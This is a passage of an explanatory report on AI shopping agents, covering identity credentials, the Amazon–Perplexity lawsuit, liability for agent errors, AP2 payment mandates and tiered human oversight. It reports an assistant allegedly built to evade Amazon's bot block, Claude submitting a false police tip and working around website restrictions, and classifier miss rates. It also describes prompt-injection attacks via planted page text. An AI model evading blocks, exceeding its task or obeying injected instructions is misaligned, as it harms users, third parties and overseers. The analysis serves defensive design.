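OpenID Connect depends on a central identity provider. A shop verifies a token by asking the provider. This makes revocation simple, and much of the software already exists. But the provider can learn which shops a person's agent visits and when. Even if Ms Adams doesn't mind a record of her bowls, she might not want the provider to know about visits to a debt adviser or a clinic.

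The main alternative is a verifiable credential, a signed statement that its subject keeps and presents herself. A bank could sign one saying that Ms Adams is a customer over 18, and her agent could show it to a shop. The shop can check the signature with the bank's public key, so it doesn't need to contact the bank. The credential can refer to her by a decentralised identifier, a name that she controls with a private key instead of relying on a provider for it. South and colleagues emphasise that credentials allow selective disclosure, so her agent could prove that she is over 18 without revealing her birthday.

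Privacy can still fail when the shop checks whether a credential has been revoked. If the shop asks the bank about that one credential, the bank learns where she is shopping. In a design from the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, the bank instead publishes a list with one bit per credential and at least 131,072 entries, about 16 kilobytes before compression. The shop downloads the whole list, so the bank can't tell which credential it is checking.

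If Ms Adams's agent uses the same identifier everywhere, shops can also combine their records to piece together her purchases without knowing her name. Using a different identifier at each shop prevents this, but then her good payment record at one shop doesn't help her at the next. The potter likewise wants buyers' agents to recognise her delivery record wherever she sells. She could show each marketplace a credential stating that she has delivered 200 orders on time, without listing her customers.

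| | Central identity provider | Credentials that people hold |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see where the agent goes? | The provider, when shops check tokens with it | Mainly the shops themselves |
| What if she loses her password or key? | The provider can restore her account | She may need new credentials from every issuer |
| Who can shut her out? | The provider, by closing her account | An issuer that refuses her, or a shop that doesn't recognise her issuer |
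| How ready is the software? | In wide use | Less mature, especially for renewal and revocation |

South and colleagues expect hybrid designs to be the most practical, such as an ordinary agent-ID token containing a verifiable credential. Shops could then keep their existing login systems, and those that wanted more assurance could read the credential.

Either system can lock people out. A migrant without accepted papers may fail the identity check, and a hobbyist who runs an agent on his own computer may find that shops admit only agents from large companies. Anyone can create a decentralised identifier, but that doesn't solve the problem because shops still decide whose signatures to trust. Shops could exclude fewer people by asking for no more identification than a transaction needs. When a customer pays $40 in advance for bowls, the potter bears little risk and hardly needs to know who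 the customer is. If the concern is that one person could pose as thousands, proof of personhood, which shows only that a distinct human stands behind an agent, may be enough.

### Amazon, Perplexity and Muse

A shop that can recognise agents can also refuse them, so an agent's maker may prefer that shops not recognise it. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop, centres on this problem. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, Kaba (2025) accused the company on Amazon's behalf of refusing to operate its agent transparently. Amazon sued days later.

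Every web request includes a user-agent string, a line of text that names the sending software. Amazon wanted the string from Perplexity's Comet to show when the assistant was active. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleged in its complaint that it had put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity had released a version of Comet designed to evade it. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the string to get around the block. The string is weak evidence because the sender writes it and nobody signs it. Signed requests, as in Web Bot Auth, would make a false name much harder to use.

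In March 2026 a federal district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon's store, although the order was on hold during the appeal. The court relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that covers anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation. It found that the assistant had permission from the customer to enter her account, but not from Amazon.

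An appeals court reversed this on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Smith (2026) reasoned for the panel that the law applies to a person or company that accesses a computer, and that the assistant is only a tool. Comet runs on the customer's own machine. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but those servers don't contact Amazon's directly. The customer is therefore the one who accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help.

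Amazon had argued that the assistant's actions should count as Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers direct it. Smith replied that this reading could make customers accomplices to a federal crime for using a shopping tool. In a brief with the American Civil Liberties Union, the Knight Institute also warned that Amazon's interpretation would chill journalism and public-interest research, since reporters use automated tools to collect information from websites too (Knight Institute, *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, 2026).

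The ruling is narrow. Smith did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for what its assistant does, and left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. The reasoning also may not protect every agent. Muse runs in the cloud rather than on the customer's computer, so it is less obvious that the customer, and not Meta, is contacting the shop.

Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, this time relying on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals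 court something that was inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If Amazon proves the facts were different, the finding on access could change, because Smith limited it to the record before the court.

Amazon had started blocking Muse the evening before. Constantin reports that customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating terms they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords. It declined Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse.

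Amazon has a reasonable case for requiring agents to identify themselves. A shop that can't tell agents from people can't trace a faulty agent or warn its owner. An Amazon spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. But Amazon also sells its own AI agents, and it told reporters that outside agents bypass the personalised pages it shows shoppers, so it has commercial reasons to keep rivals away. An identification rule would be easier to defend if it also limited a dominant shop's grounds for turning agents away. Otherwise, the rule would shut out honest agents while disguised ones kept their access.

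A customer who wins the right to use an agent also becomes responsible for where she sends it. If she is the one who enters the store when her agent does, she is also the one who breaks the store's terms when she sends an agent it has banned.

### Who pays when an agent gets it wrong

Suppose Ms Adams wants six bowls and her agent orders 60, for $400. Who is responsible depends largely on what went wrong. It might be Ms Adams, the developer that built the agent, the deployer that runs it as a service, or the pottery that sold the bowls. Meta both develops and deploys Muse, but a small firm might deploy an agent that runs on another company's model.

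| Cause of the wrong order | Who could most easily have prevented it? | What would show this? |
|---|---|---|
| Ms Adams typed 60 by mistake | Ms Adams, or whoever designed the confirmation screen | Her original instruction |
| The agent misread "six" | The developer | Her instruction beside the agent's order |
| The service had switched off a confirmation step | The deployer | Its record of settings |
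| The pottery's page hid text telling agents to order ten times as many | The pottery | A copy of the page as the agent saw it |

Existing law mostly starts from the contract between buyer and seller. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, is law in every US state except New York, which has its own statute. Under section 14, two programs can form a binding contract even if no person knew of the deal or reviewed its terms. A program and a person can also form one. So Ms Adams can't escape the order just because she never saw it.

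Under Section 10, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program can cancel the mistake's effect if the program gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must promptly tell the other side, return or destroy what she received as instructed, and not have benefited from it. The parties can't waive this right by agreement.

The rule, which comes from a 1999 statute, covers a person dealing with a machine, so it may protect someone who deals for herself, like the potter, better than someone who delegates to an agent, like Ms Adams. If the potter types $4 instead of $40 and a buyer's agent accepts at once without asking her to confirm, she has a good argument for cancelling. If Ms Adams's agent misreads her, the error didn't occur in her own dealings with the pottery's software. She would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is less certain and usually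 requires more than a bad outcome.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. The model law is a template and has no force until a country enacts it. It lets the parties agree in advance on who a program's action is attributed to. If they haven't agreed, the action is attributed to the person who uses the program for that purpose, which again points to Ms Adams.

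The Model Law makes an exception when the user couldn't reasonably have expected an automated action. The other party can't rely on the action if it knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. If buyer-71 ordered 6,000 bowls for a flat in Ohio, the pottery should have known something was wrong. An order for 60 is harder to judge, because a café might want that many. A record of the conversation would help, since a mention of "dinner for six" should have made the pottery suspicious.

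These rules settle whether the sale stands, but Ms Adams may still have a claim against the company behind her agent, and there are good reasons to let her recover. Suppose an agent handles 10 million orders a year, gets one in 1,000 wrong, and each error costs $30. The errors cost $300,000 in total, but the expected loss on a single order is only three cents, so no customer has much reason to investigate. A company that had to refund every error would gain by spending up to $300,000 a year to eliminate the errors. It also sees all the complaints together and can find the common cause.

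If the developer had to pay for everything, customers could give vague instructions and then claim refunds for choices they regretted. A small developer might be unable to get insurance and leave the market to larger ones. A fairer split would make the developer responsible when the agent departs from a recorded instruction and the customer responsible for the instruction itself. This liability can also give developers a reason to keep safeguards despite competitive pressure to drop them, but only if they can't disclaim it in their terms.

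A merchant has a weaker case for shifting the blame when the faulty program is its own. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a grieving customer wrong information about a refund. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

Merchants can try to settle the question in their terms by treating whatever a customer's agent chooses as the customer's own choice. This is sensible up to a point, because the pottery can't see what Ms Adams told her agent and shouldn't have to take back 54 bowls whenever someone blames the software. But such a clause also helps a shop whose own confusing page caused the error. It shouldn't protect a shop that deliberately tricks agents, and it can't remove the right to correct errors under section 10. It also doesn't stop Ms Adams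 from claiming against her agent's maker, who isn't a party to the shop's terms.

Responsibility for harm is harder to assign when several agents cause it together. If one agent collects hotel prices, another predicts demand and a third sets rates, they could together raise every room in a town to the same high price, even if each did only what its owner asked. One proposal is to treat such a group as a single accountable entity, much as the law treats a company whose departments jointly cause harm. A victim could then claim against the group without proving which agent was at fault, and the members would divide the cost among themselves afterwards.

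For this to work, the group needs a known list of members and money to pay victims. Agent IDs could supply the list, but agents may work together for a minute and never again. Deposits could supply some of the money. If 12 agents each put down $50, the group can pay $600, so a victim who lost $5,000 would still be $4,400 short unless the firms behind the agents owed the rest. If she could claim the full shortfall from any one firm, she would probably choose the richest, and a firm with a minor part in the harm might pay for most of it. The proposal seems better suited to lasting teams of agents under a joint contract than to unconnected agents that happen to trade.

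### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Some mistakes affect people who have no contract with anyone involved. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder when it had none (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, 2026). The model's job at the time was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out (Associated Press, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved*, 2026).

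CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. That was 81 days after the tip, and the police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic disclosed other cases in a report published two days after it told the police. Anderson mentions one in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped first. Southern (2026) writes in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Claude had also worked around website restrictions during tests and internal use, and that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

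Responsibility is unusually clear here and lies with Anthropic alone, which built the model, ran it and set its task. No customer had asked for a tip, and no merchant was involved. But the police couldn't tell from the form who was behind the tip, and they learned its origin only when Anthropic told them.

A signed agent ID on the request, with a contact address, would have let the police trace the tip on the day it arrived or filter it out automatically. Companies could be required to label their agents' requests without requiring identification from human witnesses, some of whom are afraid to give their names. A careless or malicious company could ignore the requirement, so it would mainly help with accidents like this one.

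A delegation token that allowed reading but not submitting forms would have helped only if software outside the model enforced it. The police site had no reason to check such tokens. Anthropic could have enforced the limit itself by sending the model's traffic through a gateway that blocked form submissions, similar to the program that approves what Muse sends to the internet. This would have been less drastic than cutting off web access.

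The law could also set a deadline for companies to tell the people affected by an agent's error. If the deadline ran from the day of the error, a company would have to review its agents' logs often enough to find errors before the deadline passed. It would have little reason to look for errors quickly if the deadline ran from the day it discovered them.

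## Signed permission for purchases

A delegation token can prove that an agent may place orders for Ms Adams, but it doesn't show which goods she agreed to buy or at what price. A mandate can show both, because it is a cryptographically signed statement of what an agent may buy or pay. The most fully specified working example is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 and later donated to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys.

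AP2 adds proof of permission to other protocols, such as UCP, which it relies on to find goods and run a shop's checkout. AP2's current rules are in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*. Developers can already run sample purchases, but the samples only simulate the payment companies.

### Five roles, and a screen without a language model

AP2 divides a purchase among five roles:

- The shopping agent finds the goods, fills the basket and carries out the purchase.
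- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the person's payment details and releases them only for a purchase she has authorised.
- The merchant prices the basket and fulfils the order.
- The merchant payment processor takes the payment.
- The trusted surface is the screen where the person sees what she is about to permit and agrees to it.

One company may play several or all of these roles. AP2 expects a language model to run the shopping agent. The merchant, the credential provider and the processor may also use one to handle messages, provided that ordinary code does the checking. Only the trusted surface must contain no language model.

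A malicious page can trick a model with planted instructions, an attack called prompt injection. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent this, and therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker. If a model produced the approval screen, a malicious website could get it to display "two tickets, €232" above a mandate to buy four tickets for €464. The buyer would approve it, and the signature would be valid. Ordinary code avoids this problem because it displays the same data in the same way every time, whatever the agent has been reading.

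According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a wallet, banking app, phone or browser can provide the trusted surface, as can a part of the shopping agent's own app that uses no model. Using the agent's own app is convenient but can leave the buyer with weaker protection. If merchants rely on the agent's provider to obtain her consent, the provider signs the mandate with its own key. In a dispute over whether she agreed, the main evidence would then come from the company whose agent she is complaining about. Alternatively, a bank or another issuer can vouch for the trusted surface, and the same credential then works with many agents.

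### Checkout and payment mandates

AP2 has two types of mandate. A checkout mandate authorises the purchase of a basket, and the agent shows it to the merchant. A payment mandate authorises the payment, and the agent shows it to the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network. Because the mandates are separate, the card network needn't see what is in the basket.

Either type can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits on a purchase the agent has yet to put together, while a closed mandate covers one particular basket. Merchants and payment companies always receive closed mandates. They also receive the open ones if the person signed only limits.

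A hash ties the two closed mandates together. The merchant signs the basket, and both mandates contain

H(merchant-signed basket)

where H is a hash function. If a thief attached the payment mandate to a different basket, the hashes wouldn't match. AP2 also requires the merchant's signature to include randomness, which stops outsiders from guessing the price from the hash.

### Buying two tickets with the person present

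Suppose Jonas Weber, in Hamburg, wants two concert tickets and will pay up to €120 each. In the human-present mode, he approves the exact purchase. His agent finds two seats in block C at €112 each, plus an €8 booking fee, for a total of €232. The remaining steps follow AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The box office signs the basket and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to the trusted surface, in this case Jonas's banking app.
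3. The app shows him the tickets, the total and the card. He approves with his fingerprint, and the app signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to his wallet, which acts as the credential provider. The wallet checks it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the box office, which confirms that Jonas approved the basket it is about to sell.
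6. The processor confirms that the token belongs to that basket and takes the €232. The processor and the box office each issue a signed receipt.

### Buying the same tickets without him

Now suppose the tickets go on sale on Friday at 10 a.m., when Jonas is at work. In the human-not-present mode, he sets limits on Thursday evening and leaves the agent to buy within them. In readable form, the two open mandates might look like this:

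```
OPEN CHECKOUT MANDATE
seller:      Hafen Box Office
items:       2 tickets, each from block B or block C
agent key:   7f2a...90de
expires:     Friday, 12:00

OPEN PAYMENT MANDATE
amount:      at most EUR 240
payee:       Hafen Box Office
card:        ending in 4242
use with:    the checkout mandate above (hash c81d...3e07)
agent key:   7f2a...90de
expires:     Friday, 12:00
```

Jonas approves the open mandates on the same banking app. On Friday, the agent fills a basket, creates closed mandates for it and signs them with its own key. Because the open mandates name that key, a thief who copied them couldn't use them with another agent. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire no later than the task requires.

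| Who checks? | Jonas approves the basket | Jonas signs limits in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Jonas | The tickets, the total and the card | The limits only |
| Box office | The approval is genuine and covers the current basket | The same, and the seller and tickets are on his lists |
| Wallet and, where involved, card network | The approval of the payment is genuine | The same, and the amount, payee and card are within his limits |
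| Payment processor | The token belongs to this basket | The same, and the basket is linked to his open mandates |

The limits don't quite match his instructions. AP2 defines a maximum for the whole payment but none for each item, so "up to €120 each" becomes €240 in total. The agent could buy one ticket for €92 and another for €140, plus the €8 fee.

Developers also have to be careful with units. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum in whole cents, so Jonas's €240 limit is written as 24000, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. Its example of a budget for repeated purchases, 1000.00, appears to be in dollars. Software that confused the units could turn Jonas's limit into €2.40 or €24,000.

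An item list can also mislead Jonas even when the screen works properly. His agent writes the list and gives each ticket an ID and a title, but under the rules in AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, the merchant compares only the IDs. A manipulated agent could put the title "Block C, front row" beside the ID of a seat at the back, and the banking app would show Jonas that title. The app could prevent this by looking up each ID with the box office before displaying the list.

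Jonas's €240 limit is in the payment mandate, which the box office doesn't see unless it processes its own payments. This helps Jonas, because a seller who knew his limit could charge right up to it. AP2's first version gave buyers less protection. The buyer's agent shared a description of the request with the merchant, and in the designers' own example that description included the budget.

The designers say that signed limits strictly bound what a manipulated agent can cost its user, which is true for a single purchase. But if Jonas's agent used the same open mandates for two baskets at once, he could end up with four tickets and a bill for €464. AP2 prohibits this reuse and lets wallets, networks and processors reject overlapping mandates, but it doesn't require them to. The protection therefore depends partly on ordinary code that stops the agent's model from signing twice.

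### How a merchant brings the person back

A merchant or payment company that refuses a mandate returns an error. AP2 defines four:

- "invalid_credential" means that the mandate failed verification, for instance because of a bad signature. The attempt ends there.
- "invalid_mandate" means that the mandate doesn't permit the purchase. This also ends the attempt.
- "unresolved_constraint" means that the software can't tell whether the purchase meets one of the limits. The agent can go back to the person for direct approval.
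- "mandates_not_supported" means that the recipient doesn't accept mandates for this action, so the person may have to use an ordinary checkout.

Suppose Jonas doesn't want seats behind a pillar. AP2 has no standard limit for this, but it allows developers to define new ones, so his agent adds one called "clear view". The box office's software doesn't recognise it. Under AP2, an unknown limit counts as failed, so the box office returns "unresolved_constraint". The agent started the purchase without Jonas, but now it notifies him, and he looks at the available seats, picks two and approves the exact basket.

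This gives buyers a clumsy but useful checkpoint, because any limit the merchant can't evaluate should stop the automatic purchase. But the good seats may be gone by the time Jonas sees the message.

Merchants can also ask for confirmation. In an example from the first version of AP2, a user wants two tickets in Las Vegas for up to $1,000, as close to the main stage as possible. The merchant has three kinds of seat that might suit and asks to show them to the user, but it could just sell the cheapest tickets that qualify. The designers expect merchants to weigh the risk of losing a sale by asking against the risk of returns and dissatisfied customers. A shop that accepts returns has much more reason to ask first than a box office that gives no refunds.

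### What the mandates can prove in a dispute

If Jonas disputes the charge, the card network can gather the two mandates and their receipts. It then recalculates the hash of the basket, checks the signatures and confirms that each receipt refers to the right mandate. If everything matches, the mandates are evidence of what Jonas and the companies saw.

How much the signed record helps the buyer depends on what went wrong. If the agent put tickets for the wrong night in the basket and he approved the purchase, the record counts against him. If he signed only limits and the agent bought seats in block F, the open mandate shows that he had allowed only blocks B and C, so the box office should have refused the order. But if the agent bought two seats behind a pillar in block C for €232, and the mandate had no "clear view" limit, every check succeeds and nothing in the mandates supports his complaint.

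Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) criticises AP2 on similar grounds. It explains that the protocol's records can show what information each participant received, but argues that they don't help when an agent buys something its user didn't approve. This criticism is fair when an agent makes a bad choice within the signed limits, but too harsh when a purchase breaks them, because AP2 is designed to block or expose such purchases. Wagman's *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) similarly distinguishes permission to spend from permission to judge.

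Some retailers, including Target, already treat an agent's choices, good or bad, as the customer's own, according to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026).

AP2's first version would have kept a better record of what the buyer wanted, because its "intent mandate" had room for the agent's understanding of the request in plain language. In version 0.2, the agent must still restate the request for the user to approve, but the mandate's standard fields no longer include that restatement. The new limits are easier for software to check, but they leave out wishes such as "two seats together with a good view". A mandate could contain both, so that software could check the seller, items and price, and a person settling a dispute could read the restatement.

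AP2 leaves the dispute procedure to others, including how long companies must keep the evidence and how anyone obtains it. This could matter to Jonas because a concert may take place nine months after the sale. The card network may have the payment mandate, but that contains only a hash of the basket, so the network would need to get the basket itself from the box office or his agent. The designers think an automatic way to retrieve it would be valuable but haven't specified one. Jonas's agent holds his copy, so he should be able to export it in case he changes providers.

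The current version also doesn't support passing a mandate from one agent to another. If Jonas's agent hires a specialist ticket agent, the specialist can look for seats but can't complete the purchase, because the open mandates name the first agent's key. This is safe but inconvenient, and it could tempt developers to share keys between agents.

### Recording the terms that an agent accepts

AP2 doesn't specify what a merchant must put in the basket it signs. The basket may include a returns policy, but it needn't include all the terms of sale, such as whether Jonas gets a refund if the band moves the concert. In June 2026, the American Arbitration Association and the company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol to fill this gap.

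Each seller publishes its terms at a standard web address. There are three levels of proof. Under Legal Context Protocol's *Level 1*, the lowest, an agent that finds the terms and goes ahead has consented to them. At the second level, the agent checks the terms against a published hash before it pays, and at the third, it also signs its acceptance. Once the parties attach the hash to the payment, each can show it if the other later substitutes different terms.

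PYMNTS reports that the protocol halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off. But the protocol's stewards write in the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* that it is "not a checkpoint in the transaction" and doesn't slow or block a deal.

Under the draft Legal Context Protocol, the buyer's own software compares each deal with a policy that the buyer has set. It pauses a deal for review if the deal is above a set value, lacks required information, or involves an unfamiliar seller or jurisdiction. The reviewer can be a person or a supervising agent. The draft recommends human review of signed acceptances above the set value but does not require it.

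In one of the draft's examples, a business buyer requires human approval above $10,000. Under that policy, Jonas's agent could accept a no-refund clause on €232 of tickets without asking him. A consumer would need a much lower threshold or, better, a rule based on the terms, such as "ask me before accepting any sale without refunds". Without such a rule, the lowest level could bind him to terms he has never seen, and the higher levels would provide proof that he was bound.

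### EMVCo's shared record of intent

Both protocols work best for a single purchase. Standing instructions are harder to handle because earlier purchases affect whether a new one is allowed. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a person who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. If the first three orders cost $70 each, a fourth for $100 would exceed the limit, even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong.

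AP2 has a budget limit for such cases, and whoever checks it must add up the earlier payments. The check may fail if the mandate allows two cards from different providers. Each provider might see $280 of spending and approve it, even though the total is $560.

EMVCo, the technical body for card payments, released a draft framework for this problem on 1 September 2026. Six card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, own EMVCo (Subscription Insider, *AI Agents Raise a New Question*). EMVCo (2026) proposes "Intent Services", which would let merchants, banks and other participants register a consumer's instructions, look them up and keep them current. In the grocery example, both card providers could check the same running total.

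The shared record would make budgets more reliable but reduce privacy somewhat. Under AP2, the agent reveals only the limits relevant to a purchase, whereas an intent service could build up a list of what a person plans to buy and how much she will spend. The service's operator could also become a gatekeeper if banks declined every agent payment that it hadn't registered. EMVCo's draft limits retrieval to authorised participants, but a consumer would also need to be able to see and correct her own entry. The draft was open for comment until 30 September and imposes no requirements yet.

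The three designs mostly complement each other. AP2 would show that Jonas allowed his agent to buy these tickets, the Legal Context Protocol would show which terms the agent accepted, and an intent service would show how much of his budget was left.

### From approving purchases to signing limits

The roadmap in the first version of AP2, 0.1, put human-present purchases first and listed purchases without a person present as a possible addition in version 1.x, though the same document already described how a user could sign an intent mandate and leave. Support came sooner, in version 0.2, which Google released on 28 April 2026. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* gives the same date for Google's donation of the protocol to the alliance. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* presents human-not-present payments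 as a critical update, with limited-run tickets as the example.

AP2 may be shifting toward purchases made without a person present. Under version 0.1, its home page offered three code samples, two labelled human-present and none labelled human-not-present. The August 2026 documentation has four, and the first two are for purchases without a person present. According to the documentation, an ordinary online checkout can often replace the human-present mode, so AP2's distinctive use is increasingly for purchases when no person is present.

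The mandate format also lets people make fewer decisions. One signature can cover monthly purchases for a year, replacing 12 approvals. The cap on the number of purchases and the expiry date are both optional, although AP2 recommends a short expiry period.

The other reading is that this was planned delegation with better proof. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, points out that people may consent to a purchase in advance and the agent may make it later. Banks and regulators will still ask what the user authorised and whether the agent stayed within those limits. Version 0.2 makes those questions easier to answer. The first version relied partly on a merchant's interpretation of a plain-language request, while the second has defined limits that software must check, a key tied to one agent and an error that can bring the user back into the process. The documentation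 also strongly recommends that agents show users their active mandates and notify them of purchases made in their absence.

The documents support the view that the designers intended to delegate purchases to agents, since they planned for purchases without a person from the start. But a planned change can still leave people with less control. Many consumers seem wary of this delegation. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports a survey in which 56% would let agents search for and compare products, but only 37% would let them authorise payments.

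How much of a purchase people decide will depend largely on the limits they sign. When Jonas's mandate names two blocks of seats at one box office and expires at noon, he has made most of the decision himself. AP2 would also accept a mandate with a high spending limit, no list of items and no expiry date, but signing one would be much like handing the agent his card.

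## Pauses and trading clocks set to human speed

Jonas's mandate limits what his agent can buy, but a purchase within those limits can still look suspicious, for example if the seller opened its shop that morning. A checkpoint would stop the purchase until a person had looked at it. It wouldn't help the potter whose offers arrive too late, because she needs a slower market clock. If a market gives all sellers an hour to make their offers, someone who needs 40 minutes to reply can compete. The extra time wouldn't stop Jonas's agent from paying a fraudster, however.

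### Deciding which purchases should wait

Since people can't watch every transaction as it happens, Tomašev and colleagues propose tiered oversight. AI overseers watch the market in real time, enforce basic rules and flag signs of fraud, manipulation or systemic risk. Automated adjudicators then take the flagged cases and may temporarily hold a transaction or account while they gather data. Human experts see only the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases.

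The proposal leaves open which cases are serious enough to need a person. A sensible rule is to pause a purchase when

e × L × r > c + d

Here e is the chance of an error, L is the loss if the faulty purchase goes ahead, r is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, c is the cost of the review, and d is the cost of the delay. The earlier formula for checking small payments combined e and r into one number. This one separates them because a pause achieves little if the reviewer misses most errors.

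Suppose Ms Adams's agent wants to pay $900 for a non-refundable holiday flat, and monitoring software puts the chance that the listing is fake at 5%. A reviewer who catches 80% of fakes saves her an average of $36. Three minutes of the reviewer's time cost $1.50 at $30 an hour. The delay costs another $2 on average, because there is a 2% chance that someone else books the flat in the meantime, which would cost her $100. The pause is worthwhile because its total cost is $3.50, far less than the $36 it saves. For six bowls that the potter will take back, the loss might be only $10 in postage. If the chance of an error is 1%, the same review saves an average of 8 cents, which is less than the cost of the reviewer's time. Making purchases easy to reverse is therefore one of the cheapest ways to reduce the number of checkpoints a market needs.

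A hold also needs a time limit and a default outcome, in case no reviewer gets to it. Without a time limit, a seller could wait indefinitely for money because of a false alarm. Cancelling is the safer default for a payment that nobody can recover, such as a transfer to a stranger. If a shop gives refunds, it makes more sense to let the purchase go ahead.

### How many reviewers a market needs

Suppose a marketplace handles 10 million purchases a day and sends 0.1% of them to human reviewers, who spend three minutes on each. That makes 10,000 cases and 500 hours of review a day, which would take about 71 reviewers working seven hours each. If the marketplace sends 1%, it needs 5,000 hours and about 714 reviewers.

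At $30 an hour, the smaller team costs 0.15 cents per purchase and the larger one 1.5 cents. Both costs are trivial compared with an average agent order of $218. But if the purchases were web pages at 0.2 cents each, even the smaller team would add 75% to the price.

A review team that is too small quickly causes long delays. With 450 hours of review a day instead of 500, the queue grows by 1,000 cases a day, and after ten days a new case has to wait more than a day. The marketplace would then have to hire people, raise the threshold for review or let cases through without review.

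The number of cases that reach people depends heavily on false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a tiered system already in use. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software on a user's computer. In auto mode, routine actions such as reading files go unchecked, while riskier ones go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block them. The classifier's quick first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions. A slower second stage, which rechecks the actions the first one flags, cut this to 0.4%. But the two stages together missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions.

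Shopping would have different error rates, but these give a sense of the scale. Suppose one purchase in 1,000 is bad. With only the quick stage, reviewers would get about 850,000 good purchases a day, which would take 42,500 hours to review. With both stages, they would get about 40,000 good purchases and 8,300 bad ones a day, which would still take 2,400 hours to review, and five cases in six would be false alarms.

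Claude Code avoids most of this work by letting the agent handle most alarms itself. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually finds a safer way to continue. The system asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. A shopping agent could similarly respond to a block by choosing a seller with a longer record. This would save reviewers' time, but new sellers might lose many orders without a person reviewing their case.

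### Approval fatigue

The most detailed recent figures on how often people approve requests without reading them come from programming. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

Most of the commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To test whether users catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. The automated classifier blocked 89%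 of the same commands.

The testers also refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, so using both checks would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to just 89.6%. This matters for tiered oversight, which relies on people to catch what the software misses.

In the pause rule, r therefore falls as the number of pauses rises. If the reviewer of the $900 flat is as inattentive as these testers, a pause early in her session saves an average of $7.65, more than its $3.50 cost. After 50 requests, a pause saves only $2.25, less than it costs. Adding checkpoints for trivial purchases can thus make checkpoints for important ones less effective.

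Shoppers may be more careful than the testers, who had nothing of their own at stake. Anthropic also used the study to justify making auto mode the default for many Claude Code users that month. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real, but points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries most about malicious instructions hidden in content that an agent reads.

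Anthropic also examined real user sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Many users also remove checkpoints themselves. Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed permission requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

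Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented for approval. They may have read plans more carefully, or the plans may have contained more to disagree with. Either way, people seem more likely to give a considered answer when asked about a whole plan than when asked about a long series of individual steps. Jonas's agent could show him the seats, the total price and the refund terms on one screen, instead of asking for permission to open the page, fill in the form and choose a delivery method.

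### The EU's duty of human oversight

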